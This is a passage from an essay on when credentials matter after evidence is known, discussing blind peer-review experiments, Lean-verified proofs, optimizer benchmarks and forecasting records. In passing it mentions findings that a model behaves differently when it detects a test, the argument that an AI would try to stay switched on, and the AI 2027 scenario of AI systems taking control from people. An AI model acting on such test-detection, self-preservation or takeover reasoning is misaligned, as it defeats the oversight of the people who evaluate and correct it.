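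In this case the expert is better at using the evidence that she and the hearer share. A patient who looks at the same scan as a radiologist would be foolish to say that he no longer needs her opinion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) says that a hearer who defers completely to an adviser's judgment should believe what he expects she would believe if she also had whatever extra evidence he has. Elga calls such an adviser a guru, a term that Goldman uses less favorably.

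Thirty years of experience don't always produce such judgment. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, Yudkowsky's concession that experience matters applies much more strongly to reading scans than to forecasting the year 2100.

Philosophers disagree about whether even an equal's opinion matters. They call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that once he has thoroughly scrutinized the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement alone doesn't tend to undermine his view. This is close to Yudkowsky's position. Elga thinks a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as her own. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects that two people with the same irrational belief could then make it reasonable just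 by agreeing, and holds that the response should depend on all the relevant considerations.

Both are partly right about a reader who might have made a mistake. The original evidence still counts, since she may have assessed it well, but so does the other person's conclusion, as a check on whether she did. She should give that check more weight the better the other person is at such assessments and the worse she is herself. If two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, neither should be confident until they have added it again.

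### Whether authority could screen off argument

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay liked the conclusion but couldn't find any support for it. He said he could rearrange a few words and make an equally plausible case that authority screens off evidence. Yudkowsky seemed to assume what he wanted to prove, that experts believe things because of the evidence.

Somebody replied that experts often change their beliefs when the evidence changes, while the evidence never changes because an expert has changed her mind. This is a good reason to put the evidence before the belief in the chain. It doesn't establish that the argument an expert offers in public is the evidence that convinced her. A lab employee may become alarmed by a private test and then, because she can't discuss it, write an article that relies on published research. The chain is then:

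Truth → Private test → Employee's belief → Published argument

If she wrote her article only to defend a belief she already had, a reader who knows that belief and how she came by it learns nothing more from the article. Authority has screened off argument, as the commenter said it could. The same is true of people who decide first and look for reasons afterwards, except that their beliefs start from something less respectable than a private test.

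Authority can also come close to screening off evidence for a particular reader. A patient who can't read scans learns almost nothing from looking at his own once he knows the radiologist's verdict. The radiologist can still learn from the scan after reaching that verdict. Weatherson argues that a rational person's judgment doesn't screen off, for her, the evidence she based it on. His question differs slightly from the commenter's, but it shows the same asymmetry. Someone who can use the evidence should keep considering it even after they or someone else has reached a judgment about it.

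So the commenter was right that Yudkowsky assumes the order of the chain. But the assumption isn't arbitrary, because a hearer can often check it by asking what first convinced the speaker and what would change her mind. If the speaker would keep her belief even after every published argument for it had failed, her belief doesn't rest on those arguments.

### Which readers and which claims the argument covers

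Yudkowsky's argument works best where a reader can check the whole case and is unlikely to misjudge it. He says that he has a minor erratum in one of Jaynes's books "because algebra trumps authority". Anyone who knows algebra can check a correction like that in a few minutes, and no later evidence could overturn it. The same is true of a short proof, or of a program whose output can be compared with what was promised. Readers who don't know the necessary mathematics or programming can't check such work themselves, so they still have to ask who made it.

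Some demonstrations take no expertise to judge. *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, considers someone wondering whether the Wright brothers' plane will fly. If she compares reputations, the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin beats two bicycle mechanics. If she can follow the brothers' calculations, and asks Kelvin for his, reputation becomes much less relevant. If she watches the plane fly, she can ignore Kelvin and, for many purposes, the calculations. Yudkowsky advises getting as close to the original question as possible. He admits that people sometimes can't, because they lack the background or time or because the information is private. They then have to judge the speaker, which he thinks they should do with "a hollow feeling".

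Empirical claims are harder to judge, even for trained readers. A statistician can find a mistake in the analysis of a single trial without knowing much medicine, and if the mistake invalidates the result, it doesn't matter who made it. To conclude that the treatment works, she also needs to know what other trials found. Finding such a mistake therefore takes less knowledge than confirming a conclusion, so readers can rely less on trust when a self-taught person criticizes a claim than when one advocates it. Even the critic has trouble when a claim rests on a very large body of evidence. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, someone gave global warming as a case where his advice shouldn't be applied. So many observations bear on it that a person who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to decide which authority to trust.

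The case for AI risk contains claims of several of these kinds. If a researcher publishes the code and data behind a finding that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, other machine learning researchers can repeat the experiment, and her degree should hardly matter to them. The argument that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on is short and in plain language, so a careful reader with no training can follow it and notice, for instance, if someone moves from "would have a reason to" to "will". That reader will find it much harder to judge how strongly the argument applies to systems that nobody has built.

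The overall probability of a catastrophe is harder still to judge. Alexander mentions a few philosophical arguments, such as the one that people are probably living in a computer simulation, that he has never heard anyone coherently refute. Nobody he has met fully lives by them. A lay reader may respond in much the same way to an argument whose conclusion is human extinction. If she knows that she would find a false version about as convincing, hearing the argument should barely change her view. The speakers' credentials shouldn't change it much either, since none of them covers the whole question. She can still make progress on the parts that she or someone else can check.

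## Experiments that hide authors' names

Researchers can test whether credentials still matter after someone has read the work, because the answer depends on the readers and the work. The usual method is blind review, in which reviewers evaluate a paper without seeing its authors' names and affiliations. If an editor sends one paper to many reviewers and chooses at random who sees the names, a consistent difference between the two groups' verdicts must come from the names.

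Such a difference doesn't prove that the reviewers who saw the names judged less accurately. If professors' papers later do better than students' papers that looked equally good, a reviewer is right to score a professor's paper a little higher. To find out whether they do, the experimenter has to follow how the papers fare. If names add information and reviewers use it well, scores from reviewers who saw the names should predict success better than scores from reviewers who didn't. If both sets of scores predict success equally well, either the names added no information beyond the papers' content or the reviewers used that information badly.

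### Uchida's conference experiment

The economist Haruka Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, ran an experiment at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational neuroscience. In late 2019, 245 reviewers scored 657 submissions on a scale from 1 to 10. Uchida randomly chose which reviewers would see authors' names, and sent each submission to two reviewers who saw them and two who didn't. Five years later, Uchida looked up how many citations each paper had and whether a journal had published it.

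| Person submitting | Average score, names shown | Average score, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| At a top 20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| At a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding the names cut the student gap from 0.53 points to 0.18 and the institution gap from 0.79 to 0.54 (the averages in the table are rounded). The evidence is stronger for students. After correcting for testing four traits at once, a change this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time for students and 18 percent for institutions. Uchida found no clear effect for gender. The reviewers never saw affiliations, so they could favor a famous university only if they knew or guessed where an author worked. Printing the affiliations might have had a larger effect.

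Students and authors from lower-ranked institutions got almost the same scores whether or not reviewers saw their names, while the others scored higher when their names were visible. This looks like a credibility excess for senior people rather than a deficit for students. But reviewers who saw names were more generous overall, so students may instead have missed out on that generosity. Students lose places in both cases, because the conference accepts the highest-scoring papers.

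Uchida calculated which papers would have been accepted if the conference had used only the scores given with names shown, or only those given with names hidden. At the actual acceptance rate of about 60 percent, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely than others to be accepted with names shown, and 1 point less likely with names hidden. The institution gap would hardly have changed (18 points against 17), because the names mostly affected papers well above the cutoff. If the conference had accepted only 30 percent, hiding the names would have cut the institution gap from 17 points to 7.

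Some blind reviewers may have recognized the authors anyway. Uchida repeated the analysis with only the 83 percent of submissions that were not available online at the time and got similar results. When blind reviewers tried to guess an author, they were usually wrong.

### Whether names helped reviewers pick better papers

Seeing names changed reviewers' scores, but blind and non-blind scores predicted later success about equally well. A submission that ranked 10 percentiles higher in score ranked, on average, 2.6 percentiles higher in citations five years later, whether or not reviewers had seen names. For publication, weighted by the journal's standing, the figures were 2.2 percentiles for blind scores and 1.8 for non-blind scores.

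Uchida also compared the papers that each kind of score would have selected, and could generally rule out that hiding the names reduced citations by more than 5 per paper. The average submission had about 26 citations, so a reduction of almost a fifth remains possible.

Citations are a flawed measure of quality, partly because famous authors attract them. Suppose a professor and a student write equally good papers, and the professor's gets 30 citations and the student's 20. A reviewer who favors professors will then appear to have picked the better paper, even though the two were equally good. This bias makes names look more informative than they are. Since names didn't improve the predictions even with this bias in their favor, hiding them may have improved the selection by true quality.

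Citations also measure attention more than truth, so this result is more useful to a conference that wants influential talks than to a reader who wants to know whether a claim is correct.

The reviewers read only a title, a 300-word description and a two-page summary. They had more use for a name than someone reading the whole paper would, because it might indicate whether the authors could finish what they described. If names help reviewers judge work, this experiment therefore had a good chance of showing it.

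### Why reviewers scored some authors lower

A reviewer might score a student lower than a professor for several reasons, even if their submissions look equally good. Students' papers may in fact do worse later, and she may allow for this correctly, which economists call accurate statistical discrimination. If she imagines or exaggerates the difference, her discrimination is inaccurate. She may have other objectives, such as filling the program with lively speakers. Or she may prefer one group to the other, whatever she expects of their papers, which economists call animus.

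To separate these reasons, Uchida measured reviewers' beliefs. In 2024, reviewers for the same conference predicted whether journals would publish each submission and how many citations it would get. They also rated how engaging the talk would be and how much it would benefit the author and the conference. Uchida estimated how strongly each belief affected the reviewers' scores, then applied these estimates to the 2019 gaps. This method assumes that reviewers formed their beliefs in similar ways in both years.

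Uchida also used the blind scores to compare submissions with equally good content. A single blind score is noisy, so Uchida corrected for this with the other blind reviewer's score. In the table, a minus sign means the component lowered the group's scores. The totals differ slightly from the raw gaps because they allow for research field and the authors' other traits.

| Component | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
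|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Accurate statistical discrimination | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Inaccurate beliefs about quality | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Other objectives | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Residual, including animus | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.73 |

For students, the largest component is other objectives, mainly because reviewers expected them to give duller talks. Nobody checked whether students' talks are duller, so this component may also include mistaken beliefs. Reviewers also expected students' papers to get about 5 fewer citations than others with the same blind scores, but the actual difference in the earlier experiment was about half a citation. Students' papers were also 8 percentage points more likely to be published, so reviewers treated being a student as a bad sign when it was, if anything, a mildly good one. However, the estimate for inaccurate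 beliefs as a whole is too imprecise to rule out zero.

For institutions, Uchida's abstract attributes the gap to "residual drivers such as animus". The evidence for this is thin. The study did not measure animus, and the residual is whatever the other components did not explain. The residual's 90 percent confidence interval runs from −0.95 to +0.07, so it may be zero.

The residual is also larger than the gap it is supposed to explain. Among submissions with equally good content, those from lower-ranked institutions scored only 0.19 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The residual is 0.49 points mainly because the reviewers in 2024 thought that authors from lower-ranked institutions would contribute more to the conference and give somewhat better talks. Those opinions should have raised such authors' scores by 0.25 points, and the residual includes this missing increase.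 Animus would explain this, but so would reviewers expressing more enthusiasm for such authors in a survey than they act on when scoring.

### Why institution rank stopped predicting citations

The estimate of zero for accurate statistical discrimination bears most directly on screening off. Within the same field, papers from lower-ranked institutions got about 12 fewer citations on average. An economist who had only the non-blind scores would conclude that reviewers were partly right to mark these authors down and, by Uchida's calculation, would attribute 0.19 points of the gap to accurate discrimination.

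But when Uchida compared submissions with the same blind scores, the difference fell from 12 citations to about 2. Papers from top institutions did better mostly for reasons that readers could see without knowing the authors' institutions. If a reviewer gives a good submission a high score, then raises it because the author works at a famous university, the reviewer is counting much of the same evidence twice.

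We would expect this result if the institution added no information once the content was known, though the estimate is imprecise. The citation figures alone are still compatible with a remaining difference of 12. The combined measure, which also counts publication, is more precise. Its 90 percent confidence interval just excludes an accurate component as large as 0.19.

Even if the institution adds nothing to what a paper's content shows about its quality, a single reviewer may still have reason to consider it. Uchida's correction for noise estimates the average opinion of a large panel of blind reviewers, and one reviewer is much less reliable. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same submission correlated at only 0.23. If that figure is used as the reliability in the formula for statistical discrimination, a lone reviewer trying to predict the panel's opinion should give her own reading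 23 percent of the weight and the average for the author's group 77 percent.

So authors' names probably gave individual reviewers some useful information, but it did not improve their predictions. Reviewers may have given it the wrong weight, or their other objectives and mistaken beliefs may have canceled the benefit.

### One paper under three labels

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, found that authors' names had a very large effect even on reviewers who had the whole paper. They used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had 54,000 citations, while Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so their affiliation couldn't explain any difference.

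A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |

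Smith's name also raised the ratings for specific qualities of the paper, such as whether the data supported its conclusions, although every reviewer read the same paper. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good first impression of someone improves a rater's opinion of qualities the rater hasn't examined. They think favoritism among friends is an unlikely explanation, since few of the reviewers could have known Smith personally.

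The reviewers plainly gave the name a lot of weight even though they had the full text. But one paper isn't enough to establish which reviewers judged it correctly. Those who saw Smith's name did best if the paper deserved publication, in which case the anonymous verdict was too harsh, but those who saw Inoua's name did best if it was poor. A laureate's papers may well be better on average than a beginner's, and if so, some adjustment for the name is reasonable. To find out how much, an experimenter would need many papers by both kinds of author and a record of how good each paper proved to be.

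This paper also divided opinion, since about half of the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject it. In Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's model of mathematicians, a name matters only to readers who are already unsure, so the model would predict a large effect here. The effect might have been smaller for a brilliant or hopeless paper.

The penalty for being unknown may be smaller in ordinary non-blind review, because reviewers there often learn who the author is before they agree to read the paper. When the invitation named the author, 39 percent of those who replied agreed to review for Smith and 29 percent for Inoua. Those who agreed to review for Inoua were more lenient than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

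### Noise and mixed results elsewhere

At another academic conference, Timothy Pleskac and three colleagues sent each of 530 submissions to at least three reviewers who saw the authors' names and three who didn't. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a press release from the association that published the study, the strongest effect by far was that reviewers disagreed with each other, whether or not they saw names. Fewer than half of the papers that one group of reviewers rated highest were also among the other group's highest rated.

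In Uchida's experiment, 30 percent of the papers that would have made the program on non-blind scores missed it on blind scores. Uchida attributes about five sixths of this turnover to differences between individual reviewers rather than to hiding the names, so a second set of reviewers with the same information would have changed the program almost as much. Pleskac suggests that conferences could hold a lottery among the best submissions.

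Names could help more when reviews are noisy, but the abstract of the working-paper version, *Blinded versus unblinded review*, reports that blind and non-blind scores predicted later publication about equally well, as Uchida found. It also concludes that the reviewers' preferences for certain authors didn't rest on well-calibrated beliefs. Reviewers who saw names at this conference favored papers whose first author was a PhD student, while Uchida's reviewers marked students down. Reviewers' attitudes to a given status evidently vary by field or conference.

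The machine learning conference ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, compared papers from before and after the change. Scores fell for the third of papers whose authors were most cited, and didn't clearly change for the rest. Acceptances hardly changed, because the conference accepted about half of all submissions and most of the affected papers were good enough to get in anyway. Sun and colleagues also tested for a steady effect across all levels of prestige and found none.

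Sun and colleagues also found that papers ICLR rejected in 2018 gathered fewer citations over two years than papers it rejected in 2017, and suggest that blind reviewers were better at spotting weak work. This evidence is weaker than a randomized result because the papers came from different years. The share of papers that first appeared online after the decision also rose from 12 percent in 2017 to 55 percent in 2018, which kept Sun and colleagues from making the same comparison for accepted papers. They add that blind reviewers may have been harsher on unconventional work, which often takes longer to attract citations.

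Other researchers have found little status bias, or the opposite of what they expected. In an experiment at the *American Economic Review*, published in 1991, Uchida calculates that authors from top 20 institutions had an acceptance rate 13.5 percentage points higher than other authors when reviewers could see names, and 11.5 points higher when they couldn't. Sun and colleagues mention a study in which more productive authors did better when reviewers couldn't see who they were.

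Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure prestige. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* compares papers accepted at 56 computer systems conferences in 2017. The most published author of each paper averaged 272 earlier publications at the non-blind conferences and 231 at the blind ones, as expected if non-blind reviewers favored well-known names. But the best-cited author averaged 34 citations per earlier paper at the non-blind conferences and 46 at the blind ones, the opposite of that pattern. Both differences are statistically significant. Because authors choose where to submit, neither comparison can establish how names affected reviewers' decisions, and the randomized experiments deserve much more weight.

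Anonymity is also becoming harder to protect. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that a language model given only a title and abstract could pick the true author from five candidates 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for human researchers. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as reviewers in *Justice in Judgment*, and all nine were biased toward highly ranked institutions when only the author's details changed.

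### From reviewers to lay readers

The reviewers in these experiments were specialists. Uchida's reviewers had finished their doctorates six or seven years earlier on average and judged work in their own subfields, but they agreed with one another only weakly. A lay reader would presumably judge the same summaries even less reliably, so the experiments don't give her a reason to ignore names, even though specialists can do without them.

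A reader who can't judge a paper's content can learn more from what Uchida found before taking blind scores into account, because those scores measure that content. Papers from top 20 institutions averaged 33 citations, compared with 20 for papers from lower-ranked ones, though some of that difference probably reflects fame. Journals published 58 percent of the papers from top 20 institutions and 53 percent of the others, a gap that could be chance. The institution would barely help her predict which papers would be published, even though she has nothing better to go on.

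These experiments also compared only people inside the research world, such as students with senior researchers, or a laureate with a beginner at the same university. Such people probably differ less in competence than trained researchers differ from the public, so status is weaker evidence of competence among them. None of the experiments compared academics with self-taught researchers, so they can't show how much a reviewer can learn from a missing degree after reading the work.

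## Ways to judge work without relying on credentials

The reviewers in those experiments had to judge a piece of writing, and they often disagreed. Some kinds of work can be tested more directly, and a hearer who can't run the test can often still find out the result. The table lists five checks, from least to most demanding for the hearer.

| Check | What the hearer has to do | What it establishes | Whose word she still takes |
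|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Find out whether independent people ran the checker | The stated theorem is true, given the axioms | Those who vetted the statement and the software |
| Reproducible code or a public benchmark | Find out whether others got the same result | The method works on that task | Those who chose the task and the comparison |
| Scored predictions | Compare many dated forecasts with events | The forecaster was accurate on those questions | Those who chose and graded the questions |
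| Answers to criticism | Follow an exchange and look up disputed points | The speaker can meet those objections | The critics, for raising the objections that matter |
| Reading the argument | Judge every step | The conclusion follows, as far as she can tell | The speaker, for leaving nothing important out |

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, as a four-page note and 17 million lines of code, without a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People announce proofs of this hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this one was correct.

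The people verifying Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis had to check the statement as well as the proof, because a computer will accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted the wording. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, and several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports the checks he ran on University of Waterloo computers and links to the scripts so that anyone can repeat them.

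None of this depends on who Alpöge is. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) explains that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. The checkers would have accepted the same files from a schoolboy. Alpöge's standing may still have won him attention. Maier mentions his Harvard fellowship and his job at Anthropic when explaining why this announcement was different from the usual ones. Checking so much code takes a powerful machine, so an unknown author might have waited longer for dozens of volunteers, but they would have reached the same verdict.

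Someone who can't read Lean still has to trust the people who vetted the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Longer statements are harder to vet. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's statement of the theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

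A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers that autumn, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't even state the main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

She also has to trust the software. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in Lean, including in the part that checks proofs. Lean now comes with several additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, so Anthropic's AI helped to check its own work. But checkers written by unrelated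 programmers also accepted the Riemann proof, so a mistake would have had to get past all of them.

The certificate doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, and it still relied on thirteen assumptions it didn't prove outright.

### Why nobody can check a catastrophe claim this way

Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says without needing a proof of it. To state "AI will cause a catastrophe" in Lean, an author would first have to define terms such as "goal" and "control" precisely. Even a formal statement about whole numbers can be wrong because it mishandles zero, and these definitions could be wrong in far more ways. The author would also have to add premises about how training shapes AI systems and how governments behave. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but people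 who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about whether such premises are true.

The next two checks in the table can't test the whole claim either. Researchers can't repeat a catastrophe to check a result, and nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. A forecast of safety is hard to confirm because each quiet year fits both a 1 percent risk and a 10 percent risk fairly well. People can still test parts of the claim, such as how current models behave.

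### Muon and the speedrun

A training method is easier to test than a prediction about the distant future. In 2024 Keller Jordan and six colleagues published a method called Muon on Jordan's web page rather than in a journal. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights, or internal numbers, as it learns from examples. The standard optimizer, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Muon treats the adjustments to a whole layer as one matrix and evens out the matrix's strength across directions, so that a few directions don't dominate.

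In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claimed that their training method learned over 30 percent more efficiently from the same data, for less than 3 percent extra running time. They also reported records in public speed contests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan hosts, competitors train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight graphics processors as fast as they can. The starting point was 45 minutes, according to the contest's description on Trendshift. Muon improved the record at the time by a factor of 1.35. In an image-recognition contest, they cut the record from 3.3 to 2.6 processor-seconds.

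Jordan took the contest's target from a training run by Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, and anyone may enter, so there is less reason to suspect that the contest favored Jordan's own method. Open entry matters because people who invent optimizers have an incentive to compare them with a badly tuned rival. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) reports that many new optimizers had a smaller advantage over a carefully tuned AdamW than their inventors claimed. In an open contest, anyone who thinks AdamW could do better can prove it by taking the record.

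Muon-type methods also did well in the Stanford researchers' tests, where they were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Later results are mixed. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which tested small models, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons that gave both the same data. When both got the same training time, Muon led on images and AdamW led on language, because the standard Muon code took up over half of the running time. That is far more than the 3 percent Jordan and colleagues advertised, but the overhead depends on the size of the model and the quality of the code. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon outperformed AdamW on much larger models, with 30 and 72 billion weights, when they processed more data at each step.

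AI companies have also used Muon for expensive training runs. According to NVIDIA, developers used it to train some of the best open-source models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5. Companies have a strong reason not to risk such runs on a method that doesn't work, although they do copy each other. So Muon's advantage appears to be real, though it varies more with the setting than the original figures suggest, and people could learn this without knowing Jordan's academic record.

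Even AI agents, which can't hold degrees, can earn credit in the speedrun. The company Prime Intellect ran AI agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps. After about 10,000 runs, they got the count down to 2,930, beating the human record of 2,990. With so many attempts, part of that 2 percent lead may be luck, which someone could test by running the winning recipe several more times.

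### How many forecasts it takes to show skill

Luck is a much bigger problem with predictions. The score for a forecast is usually the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster with the lowest average score ranks best. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

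MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a perfect forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and a rival who is always 10 percentage points off. For events that are about as likely as not, the rival's errors worsen his score by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves his score on a single question by about 0.1. He therefore has a 16 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2 percent chance over 400. MacKay won his department's contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, and concludes from his narrow margin that he probably got lucky.

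The winner of a forecasting tournament is less likely to be the best forecaster when many people compete. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many worse forecasters scored higher because their errors happened to be in the direction that events took.

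The effect was weaker when Aldous assumed that even the best forecasters make sizable errors. He also acknowledges that real forecasters probably tend to make the same mistakes as each other, which his simulation leaves out. He cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions over two further years, which luck would hardly explain. So a long record can establish skill in a way that a single win in a crowded field doesn't. A reader may do better to use the median forecast than to look for a star forecaster. In the extinction-risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

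### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI would develop in each year up to 2026. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the story was his best guess at a plausible course of events and that he never expected every detail to come true.

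In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The grader's own totals, 8 partly right and 6 wrong, don't match the rows.) In two of his most impressive hits, Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies' revenue would cover training costs within about a year, and roughly how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. He also foresaw that models would write notes to themselves while working on a problem, as they now do, and that AI agents would become useful around 2025.

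He was wrong about several important points. He expected many new chip factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, and they didn't. He expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological camps, each with its own technology. He thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research. Some of his dates were also wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, whereas he had predicted mid-2024. The post still sums up his forecast with "He got it all right", though it then partly retracts this.

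The grades are less solid than they look in the table. The grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. He counted the prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 as one of the best, but Collier lists it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones. The grader marked "the hype begins to fade" as wrong, but a commenter thought it was exactly right. The 35 predictions also amount to far fewer than 35 separate tests, because they overlap. Anyone who correctly guessed in 2021 that companies would keep building larger language models would have got several others right for the same reason.

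It is also hard to say what score an ordinary forecaster would have got. The grader compares Kokotajlo, whose counts in the table work out to about 1.3 points out of 2, with the novelist Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 in an earlier study. But Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. It would be fairer to compare Kokotajlo with other people who wrote about AI in 2021, though nobody seems to have graded them in the same way.

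How strongly one good forecast suggests skill depends on how many people made forecasts and how many of them could have done as well by luck. Suppose 1,000 people publish detailed forecasts and 50 of them have real skill. Suppose also that a skilled forecaster has a 30 percent chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo did, and an unskilled one has a 2 percent chance. On average, 15 skilled and 19 unskilled people will do that well, so a person picked at random from these 34 has a 44 percent chance of being skilled. That is much higher than the 5 percent chance for someone picked from all 1,000, but the person is still more likely to be unskilled and lucky. If the same person did equally well a second time, the chance of skill would rise to 92 percent.

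These rates are invented, and 2 percent may overstate the chance of a lucky guess in this case, because Collier recalls that few people were saying such things in 2021. Such forecasts are common today. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes one person who thinks humanity has a year or two left to decide whether to replace itself with machines, and another who says AI won't be able to do every human job within that time. With so many forecasts, some will look prescient whatever happens.

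Kokotajlo's later forecast, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems that become superhuman and take control from people. When Collier asked how much more she should believe him because of his earlier success, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological changes. The 2025 grader thought his technical predictions had been more accurate than his predictions about society, and an AI catastrophe depends on both. His record is therefore a good reason to take seriously his views on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to believe that people will lose control of it.

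### How a speaker answers criticism

A listener who can't grade Kokotajlo's forecasts can still learn from the interview how he talks about them. He agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, said he "basically missed" on propaganda, and called his idea about Diplomacy "totally wrong". When Collier suggested that people like him generally underestimate how long things take in the physical world, he disagreed. He said he had predicted no self-driving cars, and had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, when the number was already in the billions. Listeners can check what he predicted because the 2021 essay is still online.

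His organization, the AI Futures Project, graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. That is a conflict of interest, but readers could object in public, and some did. In one exchange on its blog, the reply was that *AI 2027* has systems learning continually from experience in early 2027, so their absence in 2025 was not an error. Anyone can check that date in *AI 2027*. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster scored ten of her own predictions five months early. She had concluded that AI had already refuted one, about getting a paper into a top mathematics journal, but then reported that the case was less clear than she had assumed.

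People who treat objections this way are more likely to find their own mistakes, and so somewhat more likely to be right. But a speaker loses little by admitting an error when the interviewer has the old forecast in front of her, and a clever one can concede small errors to protect a large one. The check also depends on what the critics ask. Collier said she found parts of the second half of *AI 2027*, where the takeover happens, implausible, but the two of them discussed this only in general terms. A listener who cares about that part has to find a tougher exchange or read the argument herself.

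### Reading the argument when anyone can write well

Few readers can judge every step of a technical argument, so they also consider how well the author writes. This used to be reasonable because clear technical prose took much less effort for someone who understood the subject, and Spence's model requires that kind of difference for a signal to be useful. Someone who doesn't understand the subject can now use AI to produce a fluent paper in a few minutes, so most of that difference is gone.

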